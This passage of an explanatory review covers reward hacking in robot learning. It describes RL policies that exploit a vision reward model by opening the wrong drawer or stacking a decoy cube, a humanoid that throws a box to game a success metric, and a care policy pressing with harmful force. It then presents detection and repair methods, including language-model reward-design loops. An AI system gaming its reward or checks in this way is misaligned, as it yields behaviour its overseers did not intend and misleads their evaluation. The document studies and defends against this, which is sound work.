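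Stronger optimisation makes the order of the top two scores matter more. The table shows the share of successes and the share of wrong-drawer openings with the original scores and with those two scores swapped.

| $\beta$ | Success scores higher: success / wrong drawer | Wrong drawer scores higher: success / wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% / 14% | 17% / 14% |
| 0.5 | 34% / 25% | 31% / 28% |
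| 0.1 | 66% / 33% | 42% / 57% |
| 0.02 | 94% / 6% | 9% / 91% |

Enough optimisation removes the exploit if successes score higher than wrong-drawer openings. If they score lower, success rises at first and then collapses. *CriticHack* reports such a collapse in an experiment where training could only choose among 24 preset noise patterns that steer the policy. In one run, wrong-drawer openings rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 episodes, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

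The formula also gives a reasonable approximation of the main experiment. Reweighting the starting policy's actual episodes predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer openings by 7.2. Over eight runs, including three repeats, success rose by an average of 10.0 points and wrong-drawer openings by 10.2. The formula may have underestimated wrong-drawer openings because it only changes how often existing behaviours occur, and training can also produce new ones.

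### Predicting the exploit before training

An engineer can apply the rule before training, since it depends only on the starting policy's episodes. The engineer runs the policy, labels each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores every episode with the reward model. The reward fails the check if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the episodes they would replace. The check took 120 to 512 episodes in the researchers' studies, compared with 5,040 in one training run.

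They tested the rule on a second simulated task, in which an arm had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it usually did so instead of stacking the target. The researchers therefore compared the scores of those two outcomes.

Robometer scored cubes higher when they were stacked from the second of two positions. With a nearly red decoy in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. The researchers predicted that training would make decoy stacks more common, and they rose from 20% of episodes to 69%. The researchers predicted no increase with the two cubes swapped, and decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero. They also correctly predicted no increase when training used both nearly red and blue decoys.

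Across nine studies on the two tasks, all nine predictions were correct, and the researchers made seven of them before training. This is strong evidence for the account, but applying it takes judgement. After the swap, decoy stacks averaged 0.52, well above the average of 0.34 for all episodes. Based on the comparison that worked for the drawers, decoy stacks should have increased, but they disappeared. An engineer therefore has to work out which behaviours compete in each new task. The check also covers only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to label.

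### Scoring a corrected picture

If a reward fails the check, making the optimisation gentler only slows the growth of the exploit. The researchers instead removed the visual evidence that earned the false reward. After each simulated episode, a program restores the recorded scene, returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, and renders new images for Robometer to score. If the instruction names the middle drawer but the arm opened the upper one, the new images show both drawers closed.

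This re-rendered reward cut the average score for wrong-drawer openings from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 for all episodes. Training with it raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original score. On the stacking task, with the decoy in the position that Robometer scored higher, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

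Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, made the results worse. The arm had nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, so the rule removed nearly all the reward for succeeding. After training with this rule, the policy succeeded in only 25 of 512 episodes.

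Re-rendering needs both a list of the objects named in the instruction and a simulator that can restore a scene. The real-arm policies benefited because they had trained in simulation, but a robot learning on a physical workbench cannot use the method directly. Re-rendering also hides side effects. An arm that opens both drawers can earn the full reward because the upper drawer appears untouched in the new images.

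The method also does not correct mistakes about the named object itself. If the hand hides the right cube, or pinches it without lifting it, the new images show the same misleading scene. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer has no direct information about contact forces or grip stability, and may miss failures that depend on them until the effects become visible. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, which covers a version of Robometer for a robot-learning library, also lists the lack of data on contact forces and object positions as a limitation.

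Until the arm rises, fingers resting on a cube can look the same as fingers gripping it. A lifting task is therefore safer to score from images taken after the arm has raised the cube and held it in clear view. *QT-Opt* used an even stricter test, which required the arms to drop the object in view of the camera.

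## Can language models diagnose and repair faulty rewards?

Language models can write rewards that train robots better than many hand-written ones, and they can repair some faults when given feedback on what the robot did. Researchers have done much less to test whether the models correctly identify why a robot failed. A search that tries dozens of rewards and keeps the best one can succeed without a correct diagnosis. But if the score used to compare the rewards is flawed, the search may keep a reward that trains the robot to exploit that score.

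### The automated loop

The engineer describes the task in words and gives the model the simulator's code, leaving out any reward that came with it. The model writes several candidate rewards as short programs. The system discards code that does not run, trains a policy on each remaining candidate and scores the policies. The model then receives the best candidate and information about how training went, and writes a new batch. This continues for a fixed number of rounds.

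The loop automates the trial and error that engineers do by hand. It produces ordinary code, unlike methods that use a reward model to score images throughout training. An engineer can read the code, and a simulator can run thousands of copies of it quickly.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach with GPT-4. It ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 candidate rewards, for a total of up to 400 training runs. Across 29 simulated tasks and ten kinds of robot, its rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of tasks. The learning algorithm's settings had been chosen to suit the expert rewards, which makes the result more convincing. However, Eureka selected its rewards using the same task metric that was later used to evaluate them, so the comparison doesn't cover behaviour that the metric leaves out.

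### What the numbers leave out

After each round, Eureka gives the model the values of the task metric and every reward term at several points during training. Ma and colleagues included the separate terms because the task metric alone gives "no useful information on why a reward function works or not".

For the arm that touches a cube without lifting it, this feedback would show 20 points from contact, none from lifting and a success rate of zero. If the bonus for lifting were only 5, the model could work out from the code that the bonus is too small. But if the bonus were already large enough, the model would have to guess whether exploration had failed or the contact signal was false.

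A robot can also score well while failing at the task it was given. Lee and colleagues at Meta used Eureka to train a simulated humanoid that had to walk up to a box, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a target. The robot instead learned to throw the box, which is 80 cm across but weighs only about 2.6 kg by the density given in the code. The benchmark counts a delivery as successful if the box's centre is within 10 cm of the target horizontally, so a throw can count as a success.

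### Adding images of the robot

To catch such failures, Lee and colleagues built Reward Design Agent (RDA), which shows the model what the robot did. GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward with terms for each one. After training, RDA records three episodes per policy. GPT-5 reviews images and reward-term values from each episode, scores every subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains each score. RDA keeps the candidate with the highest average score and summarises its recurring failures. GPT-5 uses the summary to revise the subtasks and then the reward code.

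In one run on the box task, the humanoid leaned its torso against the box to push it. It soon reached a success rate of 100%, although its behaviour did not match the instruction. GPT-5 noted the leaning and the weak hand contact, and concluded that the reward for moving the box outweighed the reward for using both hands. It multiplied the reward for forward motion by

$$\min(c_{\text{left}}, c_{\text{right}}),$$

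where each $c$ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well that hand is placed. If one hand scores 0.9 and the other 0.1, their average is 0.5 but the minimum is only 0.1, so the robot earns little unless it uses both hands. An engineer who rewards a cube's height only while the hand is holding it applies the same kind of condition.

Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 16 tasks, 12 with an arm at a table and 4 with a humanoid. They gave Eureka the same language model and training budget as RDA. Alignment here is how closely the robot's behaviour followed the written instruction, scored from 0 to 1.

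| Reward | Alignment, tabletop | Success, tabletop | Alignment, humanoid | Success, humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 90% | 0.70 | 42% |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 87% | 0.47 | slightly above 42% |
| Hand-written dense reward | 0.68 | 74% | 0.25 | 8% |

Both automated methods beat the hand-written rewards by a wide margin. This may be partly because each search adapted its rewards to the learning algorithm used in the comparison, while the hand-written rewards came ready-made with the benchmarks. Booth and colleagues found that a reward can work well with one algorithm and badly with another.

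The difference in alignment between RDA and Eureka is harder to interpret because another language model supplied the scores. GPT-4.1 rated five videos of each policy, four times per video. The researchers used it instead of GPT-5 to reduce bias, but the comparison may still favor RDA, which selects rewards using a similar measure, a model's rating of what the robot appears to do. Eureka selects for success. The difference is real in at least one case, the thrown box, but human ratings would be needed to confirm its size.

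### Diagnosis or search?

Lee and colleagues added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time on two tasks, pushing the box and plugging in a charger. Analysing what the robot did made the largest difference, raising average alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 55% to 83%. But the full system uses this analysis both to explain failures and to choose which candidate survives, so the result doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

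The number of candidates mattered at least as much. With one candidate per round, when progress depended entirely on good revisions, the success rate was 20%. It rose to 51% with two candidates and 100% with eight. A model that could reliably identify what to change should have needed fewer candidates.

A plausible explanation can leave the cause uncertain, as in the charger task. In one published example, the arm picked up the charger, carried it to the socket and hovered in front of it. According to GPT-5's report, the reward levelled off near the socket, leaving only a one-off bonus of 10 for plugging the charger in.

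The reward terms quoted in that report add up to about 2.7 per step while the arm hovers. If plugging in the charger ended the episode, the bonus would be worth less than four steps of hovering, so the reward would be misspecified. If the episode continued, the arm would earn more by finishing, so the problem would be exploration. GPT-5's report doesn't distinguish between these two problems.

The revised code adds a term, worth up to 2 per step, that rises steeply over the last centimetre. This would guide an arm that hadn't found the final movement, but if success ended the episode, it would also increase the reward for stopping just short of the socket. The notes accompanying the revision describe a different fault, in which the arm turns the charger to the right angle without bringing it to the socket, so they may refer to another candidate. RDA was the only method that solved this task,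 but that doesn't establish which explanation was correct.

#### A comparison of six methods

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a broader test, comparing Eureka, RDA and four other methods on a shared benchmark called BIRD, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. Five of the six methods had nearly identical training budgets, and the sixth, CARD, used about a tenth as much.

REvolve, which maintains several populations of rewards and combines parts of successful ones, did best overall. It did worse than RDA only on the humanoid tasks. No other method consistently beat the rest.

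The researchers then tested 30 design choices on nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that earned the highest return under its own reward during training
- summarising the feedback to the model
- scoring candidates by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of its history

Adding an analysis of the robot's behaviour to the prompt did not clearly help, and neither did separate feedback on each reward term. These results suggest that more detailed feedback is not necessarily better, but effects varied too widely between tasks to prove that diagnosis is useless.

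Feedback helped on some of the harder tasks. The researchers gave Eureka a budget of 16 candidate rewards and varied how many it wrote per round. This made little difference on seven of ten tasks with a simulated arm. On the other three (picking and placing an object, inserting a peg and opening a drawer), writing all 16 at once gave the worst results, so the model evidently learned something from earlier rounds when it had them.

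The language model did not learn to reproduce the benchmark's own reward. The researchers measured the distance between the two rewards with a metric that ignores potential-based shaping. Across 40 combinations of method and arm task, the distance fell significantly over five rounds in only one and rose in ten. Rewards closer to the benchmark's also did not reliably train better policies.

In a related experiment, a program checked before training whether each reward gave a scripted expert a higher score than a policy that moved at random. It rejected none of roughly 600 rewards. The check is similar to scoring a scripted lift, but random motion is a very weak alternative to compare against. In the worked example with a bonus of 5, touching earns 20, a lift earns 15 and random motion earns almost nothing, so the faulty reward would pass. Comparing the expert with a known exploit would be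 a more useful test.

Finally, the researchers combined several simple choices into two new methods, which ranked first and second overall. One of them searched without access to the benchmark score. Its success is encouraging for tasks without a ready-made metric, but the final ranking still used benchmark scores.

### When the score is flawed

Trying more rewards increases the chance of finding a good one, and also the chance of finding an exploit. Suppose that one candidate in 20 produces a policy that exploits the score and beats every honest policy. An engineer who tries four rewards has about a 19% chance of meeting such an exploit. For a search with 40 independent candidates, the chance is

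$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 87\%.$$

The engineer might also notice the strange behaviour and reject it, whereas an automated search keeps whatever scores highest. These numbers are invented. Real candidates are also not independent, because later ones build on earlier winners and may inherit any exploit in them.

The BIRD researchers checked whether high scores matched human judgement. Two of them rated videos for how fully the robot completed its task and how natural its behaviour looked, without knowing which method had produced each video. The table compares the completion ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1, with the benchmark scores.

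| Task set | Videos | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (arm tasks) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (physical care) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two weak correlations have different explanations. On Assistax, the raters were more generous than the benchmark because a robot arm could hold a convincing pose beside a patient, and the camera was often too far away to show whether its tool was touching the right place. On HumanoidBench, the raters were harsher because the score rewarded upright, forward-moving behaviour that they did not recognise as walking or crawling.

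Video also doesn't show how much force a robot applies. One policy trained to scratch a simulated patient's arm earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, yet at one point it pressed with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a 300 kg object and enough to cause severe pain. A better camera for the video judge would not solve this problem, but a limit on measured contact force would at least rule out this behaviour.

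On HumanoidBench, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two policies written by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, earned comparable rewards. This shows that the fault lay in the benchmark's own reward rather than in an odd result of training.

Two authors are too few to represent human preferences in general, and they agreed less about naturalness than about completion. These limits matter little for the hopping robot but more for a clumsy grasp that still works.

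#### Automated judges

The researchers also compared Claude Opus 5's ratings with the benchmark scores, since this model judged behaviour for RDA. On low-scoring policies, the model was about as accurate as the human raters. On high-scoring policies, its average error rose to about 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for people. RDA relies on this kind of judgement to choose between candidates, so its choices may become less reliable as its policies improve.

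Some mistakes came from videos in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The judge scored these videos anyway, and the researchers discovered the problem only when people looked at them. A confident score can therefore be based on images that contain no evidence of success.

In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) present a system meant for behaviour that is easier to recognise than to describe in code. Their example is a four-legged robot that should trot but instead pushes itself along with its front legs while dragging its hind legs. The gait looks wrong, but the robot still earns a high reward because it moves forward.

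ROOT stores every reward it tries in a tree, along with the policy trained on it, a written critique of that policy's videos and a note on what each change did. One language model proposes the next revision, another challenges it and a third decides. If a revision makes the robot worse, the search can return to an earlier reward.

On the trotting task, a video model gave ROOT's policy an average of 4.67 out of 5 and a policy from an older method 4.61. The simulator's own measure, which combines staying upright, speed, foot contacts and smoothness, was 86.8% for ROOT's policy and 9.8% for the other. The video model apparently detected little of this difference.

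People preferred ROOT's behaviour in 51% to 63% of paired comparisons with other methods. Chance alone would give 50%, so a detailed history of past failures brought a moderate advantage at best by this measure.

### What a search costs

On the tabletop tasks, each RDA search has five rounds of four candidates and trains each candidate for 50 million steps:

$$5 \times 4 \times 50\text{ million} = 1\text{ billion steps}.$$

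Lee and colleagues estimate that the 20 runs take 20 to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Four processors could cut this to 5 to 10 hours, since the candidates in a round don't depend on each other. The rounds still have to happen in order because each revision uses the previous results.

The number of steps can be a poor guide to computing time. A humanoid search used only 400 million steps but took 240 to 360 processor hours. Its simulator ran 16 copies of the robot at once, compared with about 2,000 on the tabletop tasks. The searches in BIRD trained each humanoid policy for a tenth as many steps and averaged about 24 hours on newer processors.

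Automation mainly saves the time engineers spend watching episodes, reading curves and editing code. At the earlier estimate of an hour's work per guess, automating five rounds would save an engineer about five hours. Training time does not shrink and may grow, because an automated search typically tries more rewards than a person would.

Each way of reducing the amount of training can affect the diagnosis. The searches in BIRD trained one policy per candidate reward, so an unlucky seed could eliminate a good one. Repeating every run with three seeds would triple the training.

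Another option is to shorten the runs. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this for a four-fingered hand that had to keep rotating an object without dropping it. It tested 20 candidate rewards for 150 million steps each, then used the chosen one to train for 8 billion steps. Each test was less than 2% as long as the final run and could have missed an exploit that takes longer to learn.

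In this case, the best policy trained on a generated reward averaged 5.48 full rotations per episode in simulation, compared with 4.92 for the best policy trained on a carefully tuned human reward. After further training to rely on touch and joint readings, policies based on the generated rewards also worked on a real hand.

Automatic revision also failed in this project when the models worked from Eureka's original instructions. None of five language models solved the task, even after five rounds of feedback. Eureka adds a fixed success bonus to whatever reward the model writes, but the scale of those rewards varies so widely that the bonus may be large relative to one and negligible relative to another. The models began to succeed only when Field and colleagues let them set the size of the bonus and of the penalty for ending an episode early. Listing all the available variables helped further.

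A model may therefore fail to repair a reward because the fault is in a part of the system it cannot see or edit. With Frizza's cube-lifting arm, for example, a search limited to the reward code could not have added the missing gripper control or corrected the simulated friction.

### Does the model name the right cause?

Eureka, RDA, BIRD and ROOT measured whether robots improved, not whether the model had correctly explained their failures. An engineer could test the model's explanations by planting a known fault in the reward and asking the model to identify it. Using several faults that produce similar behaviour would make the test harder.

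*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes something close to this, a benchmark that would give a coding model a deliberately broken agent and a tool for explaining its behaviour. In one small grid world, large treasures are worth 10 points and small ones 1 point. Any of several planted faults can make the agent settle for the small treasures. One is a badly chosen step penalty, which counts as reward hacking, and another is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99.

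With the lower discount factor, a large treasure two steps further away is worth only $10 \times 0.3^2 = 0.9$, less than a small treasure nearby. Raising the value of the large treasure might hide this fault without correcting it. Such a patch could score well because the benchmark scores only the repaired agent's performance and does not require the coding model to state the cause. Rachum and colleagues have so far published the benchmark's design but no results.

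Language models have been tested directly on diagnosing mistakes that a robot makes during a task, although these are not reward faults. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gave a language model a record of concepts extracted from inside a robot's policy, instead of images. On a physical robot, the model identified the right failure in 3 of 8 cases on a stove task, while a simple mechanical rule applied to the same record identified 4. On a task with cups, the model identified about 4 of 10 failures correctly, but it recognised at most 2 of 8 successful attempts as normal. The samples are tiny, but the results give no reason to trust a fluent explanation without checking it.

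Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, used a larger set of failures with known causes. In their simulation, one robot arm turns a key while another pushes the door. The door opens only if the push is strong enough and happens while the key is turned. The researchers planted faults in most of 758 attempts and used the simulator's records to identify what had gone wrong.

Researchers showed Qwen3-VL, an open model, two images from each attempt and asked whether a particular hand had acted too late. They worded each question three ways and used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well the answers separated attempts with a late hand from attempts with too weak a push. Depending on the wording, the score ranged from 0.468 to 0.976 for the hand with the key and from 0.368 to 0.973 for the pushing hand.

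Even when the model's answers were poor, a simple classifier that read its internal activations identified the late hand almost perfectly, with scores of 0.987 and 0.984. An engineer who asks for a diagnosis in only one way could therefore get a wrong answer even when the activations contain the information needed for the right one.

Other causes were impossible to identify from the available evidence. When the key hand was late, a strong enough push looked the same as one that was too weak, because the force needed to open the door was hidden. Neither a passive sensor nor a better language model could have told them apart, so the robot had to try again with a correction.

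Bonin and colleagues tested how this affects repairs by replaying 386 failures, with up to two attempts to correct each one. A policy that committed to a single cause repaired 211. A more cautious policy checked only whether the two hands had acted at the same time, applied the matching correction, and corrected both timing and force if that failed. It repaired 297, as many as a policy that knew the true cause.

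Knowing the true cause still led to more repairs on the first attempt, 289 against 200. A second attempt takes little time in a quick replay, but for a faulty reward it can mean hours of retraining, so a correct first diagnosis matters much more there.
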